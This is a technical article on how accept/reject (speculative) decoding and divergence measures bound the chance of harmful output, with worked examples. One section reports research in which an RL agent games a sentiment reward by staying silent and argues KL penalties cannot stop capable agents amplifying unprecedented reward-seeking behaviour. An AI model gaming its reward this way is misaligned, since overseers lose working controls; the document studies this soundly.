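# Distributional guarantees from token-level verification in language model decoding

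## Draft, verifier and target: how accept/reject decoding works

Accept/reject decoding generates text using a draft model and a verifier. The draft model, usually a small language model that needs little compute, proposes the next few words, and the verifier accepts or rejects them one at a time. Engineers adopted this method for speed, since a large model can check several proposed words in about the time it needs to write one. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (Kumar, Dao and May, 2026) describes the best-known form, speculative decoding, as a standard way to accelerate language models. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's AI Overviews as a product that uses it.

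This arrangement also matters for safety, because every drafted token must pass the verifier before it reaches the reader. If the verifier is the more trusted of the two components, some verifiers provably make the finished text about as safe as text generated by the verifier alone. With other verifiers, the text as a whole is more likely to be harmful than the verifier's own text, even though every token passes the check.

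### From next tokens to whole texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prefix, which is the prompt plus any text generated so far, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoder is the program that turns those probabilities into text. It samples one token from them, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until it draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

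Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole text. For a text of $T$ tokens, with the prompt left implicit,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

If the tokens in a three-token reply have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, each given the tokens before it, the reply has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) derives this product formula by repeatedly applying the definition of conditional probability, so the formula does not require the tokens to be independent. The next-token probabilities after every possible prefix determine a distribution over complete texts.

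Baptista and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at around $10^4$ tokens and a few paragraphs of English at around $10^2$ tokens, which gives about $10^{400}$ possible texts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents these texts as the leaves of a tree that branches once per token. Computing the probability of one leaf takes about a hundred multiplications. The probability of a class of texts, such as all those that explain how to make a certain poison, is a sum over more leaves than any computer can visit. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes the same contrast in terms of complexity theory, where next-token probabilities can be easy to compute even when exact conditioning on a property of the complete text is hard. Much of the difficulty in controlling harm token by token comes from this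 gap.

### One round of drafting and checking

Here $q$ denotes the draft model's distribution and $p$ the target distribution, which the decoder is supposed to sample from. Usually $p$ belongs to a large model that also serves as the verifier. (Zhang and colleagues swap the two letters.) Both distributions are taken after any sampling settings have been applied. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) point out that using temperature, top-k filtering and similar settings is equivalent to ordinary sampling from an adjusted distribution. For instance, always taking the most probable token is the same as sampling after moving all the probability onto that token. A guarantee about "the model" is therefore a guarantee about the model at particular settings, such as a given temperature.

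In each round, the draft model first writes $k$ tokens one after another. Zhang and colleagues use $k=5$ by default. The large model then processes the prefix and all the drafted tokens in a single parallel pass, which is possible because the tokens already exist. This pass gives $p$ at every drafted position and at the position after the last.

The decoder checks the drafted tokens from left to right, accepting each token $x$ with a probability $a(x)$ that may depend on the prefix. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft, because the draft model generated those tokens as a continuation of the rejected one. It then draws a replacement from a distribution $R$, set by the recovery rule, and the next round starts from the new prefix. If every drafted token is accepted, the decoder adds one extra token from the large model. Each round yields between one and $k+1$ tokens. In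 an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a 97-million-parameter model produced a 38-token sentence in nine passes, with a 6-million-parameter model drafting.

The acceptance rule and the recovery rule together settle what comes out. Call the decoder's own output distribution $\pi$. Zhang and colleagues show that, after a given prefix,

$$\pi(x)=q(x)\,a(x)+\Big(1-\sum_u q(u)\,a(u)\Big)R(x).$$

A token appears either because the draft model proposes it and the verifier accepts it, or because the verifier rejects a proposal and the recovery rule draws the token. The bracketed term is the total probability of rejection. Multiplying $\pi$ over positions, as with $p$, gives the decoder's distribution over whole texts.

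Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the reply can open only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The draft model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6, and the target model gives it 0.1. Speculative sampling accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1,p/q)$, where $p$ is the token's probability under the target and $q$ is its probability under the draft. It therefore accepts "Sure" one time in six and "Sorry" every time. The probability of drafting and accepting "Sure" is 0.1, and for "Sorry" it is 0.4, which leaves a 0.5 chance of rejection. After a rejection, the method samples from the residual distribution, which is proportional to $\max(p-q,0)$ and here contains only "Sorry". The final probabilities are 0.1 for "Sure" and 0.9 for "Sorry", the same as the target's.

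If we keep the acceptance rule but replace the recovery rule with a fresh draw from $p$, the output no longer follows $p$, even though the replacement token comes from the large model. Half of all rounds end in a rejection, and a tenth of those now produce "Sure", which raises its probability to 0.15. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this shortcut as a widely used approximation, and *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) also reports that systems often resample the first rejected token from the target model.

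### What the verifier checks

Papers use the word "verification" for at least three operations. The one in the example compares two probabilities, $p(x)$ and $q(x)$. If the draft model proposes a token too often, it rejects some of those proposals, in proportion to the excess.

A threshold test leaves $q$ out of the acceptance rule and checks only whether the target model might have written the token, not how often it would have done so. *Speculative Decoding*, a page of NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM documentation, describes an optional test of this kind for the "thinking" phase of reasoning models. The software collects the target model's top few tokens, drops any whose log-probability is too far below that of the first, and may accept a drafted token if it is among those left. Several of the faster verifiers that Zhang and colleagues compare also use yes-or-no tests, applied to the token's probability,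 its rank or the shape of the target distribution. In the toy case, a rule that accepts any token with $p(x)\ge 0.05$ accepts both openings every time, so the output follows the draft model's distribution and "Sure" appears with probability 0.6.

Other systems score the text itself, with a reward model or a classifier. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) works on whole steps of a mathematical argument instead of single tokens. A process reward model, trained to grade intermediate steps, scores each drafted step. Steps above a threshold stay, and the large model rewrites the others. In the formula above, $a$ is a function of the reward and $R$ is $p$, so the output mixes steps from both models. The method departs from the target distribution on purpose. The paper argues that matching that distribution exactly wastes good steps to which the large model assigns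 low probability.

Safety classifiers can also serve as the verifier. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents one that labels each token as safe, unsafe or controversial during generation. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train one to score a prefix by the average harmfulness of its likely continuations. Their example is "To build a bomb, first you must", which a detector of explicit violations may pass as safe because it contains no instructions yet. Neither classifier's score depends on $p$ or $q$ at the current position. A verifier built on such a score can catch harmful text that the large model is likely to generate, which no comparison with $p$ can do, but its acceptance decisions no longer tie the output to any model's distribution.

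### Vetoes and corrections

A veto removes a token that fails a test and redistributes its probability among the remaining tokens at that position. A correction adjusts the probabilities so that complete texts occur at the intended frequencies. The two are easy to confuse because both remove bad tokens.

The difference is clearest in constrained decoding, where a program masks any token that would make the output ungrammatical, for example when the output must be valid computer code. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives a small example in which only two strings are allowed, "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60 per cent of the time and with "b" 40 per cent. After "a" it stops with probability 0.1, and after "b" it writes the required "a" with probability 0.01. Otherwise it produces a forbidden string. Masking doesn't change the first choice, since both openings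 can lead to an allowed string, but it then forces the ending, so "ba" comes out 40 per cent of the time. If one instead let the model write freely and kept only the allowed strings, "a" and "ba" would appear in the ratio $0.6\times0.1$ to $0.4\times0.01$, and "ba" would make up 6.25 per cent of them.

The mask made every output legal, but it did not reduce the probability of a branch from which the model almost always went wrong. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) has a similar example with 17 valid strings that should be equally likely, where masking gives one of them half the probability. To correct for this, the decoder would have to weight each candidate token by the chance that the model, continuing from there without the mask, produces an allowed text. That chance is one of the sums over the tree that nobody can compute in general.

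### Aligned decoders, harmful sets and guarantees

Safety methods that act during decoding don't change the model's weights. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) treats them all as maps from one distribution over responses to another. Some generate several complete responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Others, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains, multiply each next-token probability by a factor that grows with a reward and then renormalise, which produces a tilted distribution. An *aligned decoder* here is a procedure whose output is meant to follow an aligned reference distribution. The reference might be a safety-trained verifier's $p$, a tilted version of it, or a small model that someone has reason to trust. Showing that the output matches the reference, exactly or approximately, requires a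 separate proof.

The *harmful set* $H$ is the set of complete outputs that count as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues note that listing its members is infeasible in practice, so they define it through an oracle, anything that can label a text harmful or harmless: a blacklist of words, a trained classifier, a human moderator. They also assume that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows it. That is convenient for their algorithm, which can stop exploring a branch once it has turned bad, but it doesn't fit every kind of harm. A paragraph that repeats a dangerous medical myth is a different thing when the next sentence refutes it. Here $H$ contains finished texts only, with no such assumption. The quantity of interest, for a fixed prompt, is

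$$\pi(H)=\sum_{x\in H}\pi(x),$$

the chance that the decoder's finished text is harmful.

A *per-output guarantee* means that no output ever falls in a certain set. Masks give such guarantees, and *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that they concern what the decoder can emit, not the model's preferences. Such a guarantee covers exactly the texts that the test can recognise. A blacklist, for example, ensures that certain words never appear, but a harmful text without those words still gets through at whatever rate the decoder produces it.

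A *distributional guarantee* puts an upper bound on $\pi(H)$, the probability of producing an output in the harmful set $H$. It can hold even when no one can list the members of $H$. It is weaker than a guarantee that harmful outputs never occur, since it permits them as long as they are rare.

A different kind of guarantee limits the probability of individual texts. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) define a certificate that caps the probability of one particular text under every possible prompt. Adding up the caps over all forbidden texts would bound the chance of producing any of them, but the forbidden set grows exponentially with length and is hard to describe exactly. They instead use the worst single text, estimated from a finite sample. Their example is a service that handles ten requests a second, with one forbidden response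 a year considered acceptable, for which they calculate a cap of about $10^{-9}$. That is about right for one text, since ten requests a second make roughly $3\times10^{8}$ a year, and a given text could then appear about once in three years. With a thousand forbidden texts, each at its cap, the same service could produce some 300 forbidden responses a year.

Every distributional guarantee for a decoder is relative to some reference. If $\pi$ equals $p$, then $\pi(H)=p(H)$, which is reassuring only if $p(H)$ is known to be small. Nazeri and colleagues observe that safety training seldom reduces $p(H)$ to zero. The certificates of Emde and colleagues are relative to a guide model trained only on permitted topics. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* proves, under its assumptions, that the average reward of a step is no lower than the draft model's, so its reference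 is the draft model and its guarantee concerns reward rather than harm. Any absolute number in a guarantee has to come from evidence about the reference. Each scheme should therefore be assessed by whether its acceptance and recovery rules bound the probability of the harmful set, relative to which reference, and by how much.

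## Measures of closeness and what each says about the chance of harm

A proof about a decoder usually shows that its output distribution $\pi$ is close to the reference distribution $p$. Closeness can be measured in several ways, which differ greatly in how much they let the probability of a rare event increase. A decoder that is close to a safe model by one measure may produce harmful text up to ten times as often as that model does, while another measure may allow ten thousand times as often.

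We write $h=p(H)$ for the probability of the harmful set under the reference. The examples below take $h$ to be one in a million. Logarithms are natural, so divergence is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

### Total variation

The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,p)=\max_A|\pi(A)-p(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|\pi(x)-p(x)|.$$

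The harmful set is one such event, so $\pi(H)\le h+\mathrm{TV}(\pi,p)$. A distance of 0.01 allows a harm rate of about 1 per cent, ten thousand times the reference's. A decoder that samples from $p$ 99 per cent of the time and otherwise prints one fixed bomb recipe comes very close to this limit. A safer reference barely lowers the limit, which would still be 1 per cent if $p$ never produced harm.

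*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating the total variation distance to within $\varepsilon$ for texts of $T$ tokens takes on the order of $T/\varepsilon^2$ queries for next-token probabilities, and that no method does fundamentally better. For 1,000 tokens, a precision of 0.01 takes around ten million queries, and a precision of one in a million takes around $10^{15}$.

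### Max-divergence

Max-divergence looks for the single text whose probability has risen by the largest factor:

$$D_\infty(\pi\|p)=\max_x\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}.$$

If the max-divergence of $\pi$ from the reference $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, then $\pi(x)\le e^{\varepsilon}p(x)$ for every text $x$. Summing over the set $H$ of harmful texts gives $\pi(H)\le e^{\varepsilon}h$, where $h=p(H)$. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) use this proof in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* to limit how often a model reproduces protected works. If the max-divergence is $\ln 10$ and one in a million texts from the reference is harmful, then at most one in 100,000 texts from $\pi$ is harmful.

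In *Rényi Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2017) calls the equivalent property in data privacy a "bad outcomes" guarantee. The total probability of any set of outputs labeled bad changes by no more than the stated factor. If the reference never produces a text, neither does the decoder.

Few decoders can meet such a strict condition. If a decoder prints a harmless sentence once in a billion replies and the reference never prints it, the max-divergence is infinite, even though the total variation distance is only a billionth.

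### KL divergence

KL divergence takes the average of the log-ratio where max-divergence takes its maximum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p)=\sum_x\pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}.$$

To get from this average to a harm rate, replace every text by a label, "harmful" or "harmless". Relabelling throws information away, and by the data processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove for a whole family of divergences, it cannot increase the divergence. What remains is a comparison of two biased coins. With $a=\pi(H)$,

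$$a\ln\frac{a}{h}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-h}\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p).$$

If the KL is one nat and $h$ is one in a million, the largest $a$ that satisfies this is about 9.5 per cent. A decoder can reach this maximum by multiplying the probabilities of all harmful texts by one factor and those of all harmless texts by another.

A cruder version shows how the limit behaves. The terms $a\ln a+(1-a)\ln(1-a)$ never fall below $-\ln 2$, and $-(1-a)\ln(1-h)$ is never negative, so

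$$\pi(H)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p)+\ln 2}{\ln(1/h)}.$$

For the same example, this gives 12 per cent. The reference's harm rate enters only through its logarithm. Making the reference a million times safer, by reducing $h$ to one in a trillion, lowers the exact limit from 9.5 to about 4.3 per cent.

Many papers instead convert KL into total variation with Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. (Van Erven and Harremoës define total variation without the factor of one half, so their version looks different.) At one nat, Pinsker's inequality allows a distance of up to 0.71, and so a harm rate of up to 71 per cent. The two-coin comparison gives a much tighter bound for rare harms.

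KL can be small even when a rare event becomes much more likely, because it weights each log-ratio by how often the decoder produces the text. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the KL from raising an event's probability from $h$ to a still small $a$ as $a\ln(a/h)$. Suppose the reference produces harmful text once in a million replies and the decoder does so once in a thousand, but they otherwise behave alike. The two-coin formula gives a KL of 0.006 nats, while the max-divergence is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats.

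KL behaves more like max-divergence if the log-ratio hardly varies from text to text. Vyas and colleagues prove that if the log-ratio stays within a fraction $\eta$ of its mean $K$, except with probability $\delta$, then $\pi(H)\le e^{(1+\eta)K}h+\delta$. They work in bits, so their version uses powers of two. The $\delta$ is additive, as in the total variation bound, so the result is of little use unless $\delta$ is about as small as $h$. Showing that $\delta$ is that small requires knowing the far tail of the log-ratio, which is the hardest part to measure.

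### Rényi divergence

Between the average and the maximum lies a family of measures with an adjustable order $\alpha>1$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|p)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Raising the ratio to a power gives more weight to the texts whose probability the decoder inflates most. The divergence tends to KL as the order $\alpha$ falls to 1, and to max-divergence as $\alpha$ grows to infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës show that it never decreases as $\alpha$ rises. The decoder above, which raises the chance of harm a thousandfold, has a divergence of 0.006 at order 1, 0.69 at order 2 and 6.9 at infinite order.

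Mironov gives the corresponding limit on bad outcomes:

$$\pi(H)\le\big(e^{D_\alpha(\pi\|p)}\,h\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

If the divergence is one nat, the largest possible harm rate is about 9.5 per cent for KL, 0.16 per cent at order 2, one in 100,000 at order 10, and 2.7 in a million at infinite order. A moderately high order therefore gives most of the protection of max-divergence while still allowing extreme ratios on sufficiently rare texts.

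The order makes no difference in one common case, where a system draws complete texts from $p$ until one passes a filter. Van Erven and Harremoës calculate that the divergence of the result from $p$ is $-\ln p(A)$ at every order, where $A$ is the set of texts that pass. If half of the draws pass, any harm that the filter misses becomes at most twice as common. By the same formula, if $p$ produces a harmful text with probability $10^{-6}$, a decoder that produces only harmful texts, in the same proportions as $p$, has a divergence of $\ln 10^6$, or 13.8 nats.

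### Adding up over a text

A verifier works on one token at a time, so its guarantees start out as limits on the next-token distributions. For KL, the step to whole texts is exact:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the prefix before position $t$, drawn from the decoder itself. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to divide an allowance for the whole text among its tokens. Max-divergence limits add up too, because the probability ratio of a text is the product of its tokens' ratios. Mironov proves the same for Rényi divergence at any fixed order, even when each step depends on earlier results.

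Total variation has no such sum, as Price and colleagues point out, but a different argument gives a limit. Imagine generating two texts side by side, one from $\pi$ and one from $p$, with shared randomness that makes them agree as often as possible. *MINT* (2026) states the standard result that, with the best such arrangement, two draws differ with probability equal to the total variation distance. If that distance is at most $d$ at every position and after every prefix, the texts are still identical after $T$ tokens with probability at least $(1-d)^T$. An event can occur in one text and not in the other only if the texts differ, so

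$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,p)\le1-(1-d)^T.$$

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) uses the same side-by-side construction to compare an agent's model of its environment with the real environment. It adds up the chances of a first disagreement at each step, which gives the simpler and slightly looser limit $Td$.

The table applies these rules to a reply of 1,000 tokens.

| Limit at every token | Limit for the whole text | Largest harm rate when $h$ is one in a million |
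|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.001 | 0.63 | 63% |
| KL of 0.001 nats | 1 nat | 9.5% |
| Probability ratio of 1.001 | ratio of 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| Probability ratio of 1.01 | ratio of about 21,000 | 2.1% |

Max-divergence gives strong protection for a single draw, but it is very sensitive to length. With a ratio of 1.01 per token, the limit on the chance of harm reaches 100 per cent after about 1,390 tokens, which is a few pages of text.

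These are worst cases. The total variation limit is exact if, at every position, the decoder has a 0.001 chance of writing a token that the reference never writes. If the reference instead chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and the decoder chooses between them with probabilities 0.501 and 0.499, the per-token distance is still 0.001. But the KL is only about two millionths of a nat per token, or 0.002 over the text, so Pinsker's inequality keeps the total variation below 0.032. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, recommend computing both limits and taking the smaller, since either can be the smaller one.

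Li and colleagues also prove that a small total KL does not limit the divergence at the worst prefix. If the two models differ by one nat after a prefix that occurs once in 10,000 texts, and agree everywhere else, the total is only 0.0001 nats. A tiny average per-token KL on ordinary replies is therefore little evidence of how the decoder behaves after unusual prefixes that might lead to harmful text.

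### When the reference is an imitation

The KL bound also matters outside decoding. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, developers commonly penalise the KL divergence of the new model from the one they started with. They hope this will keep behaviour that was very unlikely before training unlikely afterwards. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty fails to do this if the starting model imitates a trusted person or group and the optimiser is capable enough.

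Their argument is about the value of $h$ and doesn't dispute the inequality. The demonstrator might never do a harmful thing, but the KL bound depends on the imitator's probability of doing it, which can be different. Training an imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small. This divergence is an average over what the demonstrator does, so it barely changes if the imitator occasionally takes an action that the demonstrator never would. If the imitator misbehaves once in a million times and the demonstrator never does, the divergence is a millionth of a nat. An agent that is allowed a KL divergence of one nat from that imitator can misbehave 9.5 per cent of the time. Its divergence from the demonstrator is then infinite, even though the other two divergences are small.

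Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect, so policies that earn close to the maximum are likely to be bad. They argue from four premises. First, a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out. Second, an agent trained on reward can seek out and amplify those actions. Third, policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions. Fourth, a good imitator should be especially reluctant to rule out behaviour with a short description.

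Their main theorem makes this precise for an ideal learner, which averages over all computable models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of program length. For any event that has not happened yet, each model in the average has a twin that makes identical predictions until the event and predicts reward-seeking from then on. If the twin's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's, and no data from before the event can separate the two. After the event, the imitator therefore gives reward-seeking a share of roughly $2^{-\Delta}$, and an agent can adopt that behaviour entirely with a KL of about $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ is 20, the share is about one in a million and the KL is the 13.8 nats calculated above.

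More training data helps very little. It removes the simplest unprecedented events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Using the max-divergence, a stricter measure, doesn't help either. The imitator gives every course of action in the reward-seeking plan at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the agent gives it, so the same bound applies. Total variation would be worse. Cohen and colleagues show that under a total variation limit, the agent's best policy raises the probability of reward-maximising actions only, even when the reference is the demonstrator itself.

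They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and a sentiment classifier rewarded the agent for cheerful student replies. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the agent's total KL divergence from it was limited over the whole 256-token episode. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, and the agent received a reward of 0.5 each time. The first few silences used up much of the KL limit, but later ones added almost nothing to the total. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in about 89 per cent of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in about 85 per cent.

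Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation while keeping the total KL budget fixed, which lowered the KL per token. The silences did not become less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more frequent. Total KL is therefore the relevant measure, rather than KL per token, for both decoders and trained agents.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour with a modest KL divergence. It doesn't test the premise that reward-maximising policies are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem concerns a learner that nobody can run. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but reply that the ideal learner is a model of very careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that come closer to it.

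Whether an agent uses its KL budget badly also depends on the reward. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are not very rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, yet are no more useful than it. If usefulness and error are independent and both light-tailed, relaxing the KL penalty makes the optimal policy more and more useful. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Cohen and colleagues. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent in practice, and the silent teacher failure occurred under a bounded reward, where extreme overestimates are impossible.

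An exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective satisfies a stricter bound than its KL divergence alone implies. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that this optimum is a tilted distribution proportional to $p(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no text becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under $p$. This is a max-divergence bound, but it is loose when the penalty is weak. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. Texts with equal rewards also keep their relative frequencies, so optimising this objective does not make honest answers more common relative to cheating ones that receive the same reward.

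*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds caution into the reward instead, by training the reward model to underestimate when it is uncertain. It reports that policies trained on this model did better without a KL penalty than with one. The comparison used win rates against human responses, which would not reveal a change in how often a one-in-a-million harm occurs.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter compared the result to adversarial examples in image recognition, where a tiny change to a picture fools a classifier. The commenter suggested penalising KL at several scales, from single tokens up to a summary of the whole text. However, by the data processing inequality, a summary can never diverge more from the same reference than the full text does, so the extra checks would achieve nothing without tighter budgets or a better reference.

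Cohen and colleagues propose a better reference, a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible, and it asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true demonstrator is among those models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so a KL budget relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same budget relative to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model.

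Another commenter objected that such schemes work only until someone wants an AI to do something its demonstrators could not. A second replied that if people can judge rewards in a new situation, they can probably also judge what normal behaviour would be there. A third disagreed because a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to imagine the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this. They expect their method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but don't offer a way to match the best an unconstrained system could do.

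## Exact verification: when the output matches the verifier's distribution

For some accept/reject decoders, the output distribution equals the reference distribution, so $\pi(x)=p(x)$ for every text $x$. Every measure of closeness in the previous section is then zero, and the chance of harm is exactly the target's. Leviathan and colleagues published the rule that makes this possible under the name speculative sampling. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) arrived at it independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, where $q$ denotes the target and $p$ the draft. The earlier example with "Sure" and "Sorry" used this rule.

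### The proof for one token

Fix a prefix. The acceptance rule and the residual distribution are

$$a(x)=\min\Big(1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big),\qquad R(x)=\frac{\max(p(x)-q(x),0)}{\sum_u\max(p(u)-q(u),0)}.$$

As before, $\pi(x)$ is the sum of two terms, one for accepted drafts and one for replacements. The first is $q(x)\,a(x)=\min(p(x),q(x))$. Adding this up over the vocabulary gives the total probability of acceptance, $\beta=\sum_x\min(p(x),q(x))$. Since $p$ sums to 1, the probability of rejection is

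$$1-\beta=\sum_x\big(p(x)-\min(p(x),q(x))\big)=\sum_x\max(p(x)-q(x),0),$$

which is the denominator of $R$. The two cancel, and the second term is exactly $\max(p(x)-q(x),0)$. Together,

$$\pi(x)=\min(p(x),q(x))+\max(p(x)-q(x),0)=p(x).$$

If $p$ and $q$ are identical the denominator is zero, but then the verifier never rejects anything and never needs $R$.

The acceptance probability has a second meaning. Because $|p-q|=p+q-2\min(p,q)$, half the sum of $|p(x)-q(x)|$ equals $1-\beta$. So

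$$\beta=1-\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

No exact rule that sees a single drafted token can accept more often than this one. The draft model proposes $x$ with probability $q(x)$ and the output must be $x$ with probability $p(x)$, so the drafted and output tokens can both be $x$ with probability at most $\min(p(x),q(x))$. The acceptance rate therefore measures how closely the draft distribution matches the target. It doesn't indicate the output's quality or safety, because the output follows $p$ at every acceptance rate.

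### Three recovery rules on three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with $p=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and $q=(0.2,0.3,0.5)$. The draft model proposes C too often, and C could be the first word of a harmful reply. The verifier always keeps A and B, and keeps C with probability 0.4. Accepted tokens contribute $(0.2,0.3,0.2)$ to the output distribution, for a total acceptance probability of 0.7. The residual contains only A, so the remaining 0.3 goes to A and the output distribution is $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, which equals $p$.

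Two other recovery rules look just as reasonable. One is the shortcut mentioned earlier, a fresh draw from $p$. The other is to keep sampling from the draft model until the verifier accepts a token.

| After a rejection | A | B | C | Largest ratio to $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the residual | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Draw from $p$ | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| Redraw from $q$ until acceptance | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 |

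The fresh draw from $p$ gives B and C too much probability, because accepted drafts have already supplied their full share. In general, this rule's output distribution is $\min(p,q)+(1-\beta)p$, which is at most $(2-\beta)\,p$. Redrawing from the draft model rescales the accepted part to $\min(p,q)/\beta$, which is at most $p/\beta$.

Both limits are max-divergence bounds, so they multiply along the text. If the same three probabilities held at every position, fresh draws from $p$ would produce a ten-token text made only of Bs and Cs about 14 times as often as they should, and redrawing would produce it about 35 times as often. For a harmful set to which $p$ gives one chance in a million, the bound for redrawing reaches 100 per cent after 39 tokens. An acceptance rate of 0.7 is not unusual. Leviathan and colleagues measured average rates of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for draft models about two orders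 of magnitude smaller than their targets.

Classical rejection sampling, a much older method, also redraws until a token is accepted, but its output matches $p$ exactly. It uses a stricter acceptance probability, $p(x)/(Mq(x))$, where $M=\max_x p(x)/q(x)$. Here $M=2.5$, so the verifier always accepts A, accepts B with probability 0.4 and accepts C with probability 0.16. The accepted tokens then make up $(0.2,0.12,0.08)$ of all proposals, which is $p$ divided by 2.5, so they are already in the right proportions and redrawing after a rejection preserves them. The drawback is that the verifier accepts only 40 per cent of proposals. The token that the draft model most underweights relative to $p$ sets $M$ for the whole vocabulary, and if $q$ gives zero probability to any token that $p$ can produce, $M$ is infinite and the method fails.

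Leviathan and colleagues point out that one could also make a single classical attempt and, if it fails, draw from $p$ directly. This is exact too, but slower. Drawing afresh from $p$ after a rejection is correct for the classical acceptance rule but not for $\min(1,p/q)$, so whether an acceptance rule keeps the output exact depends on the recovery rule used with it.

Drafting several tokens for the same position raises the acceptance rate while keeping verification exact. *Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling* (Khisti, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) derives the best possible rate when the draft model supplies two independent tokens and the verifier may choose between them. In the three-token example, this rate is 0.86. At least one of the two drafts is an A with probability $1-0.8^2=0.36$, but the output must be A half the time, so the recovery rule has to supply the remaining 0.14. With one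 draft, the acceptance rate can reach 1 only if $p=q$, but with two it can reach 1 for a range of targets. For example, if the draft model gives two tokens equal probability, the verifier can always accept one of the drafts as long as the target gives each token between 25 and 75 per cent.

### From one token to the whole text

The extension to whole texts is an induction on length. An empty text has probability 1 under both the decoder and the target. Suppose the decoder produces the prefix $x_{<t}$ with the target's probability, $p(x_{<t})$. The next token is an accepted draft, a replacement, or the extra token after a fully accepted draft. The first two cases together are one application of the single-token rule, so they give $p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})$, and the extra token is a direct draw from that distribution. Either way,

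$$\pi(x_1,\dots,x_t)=p(x_{<t})\,p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=p(x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

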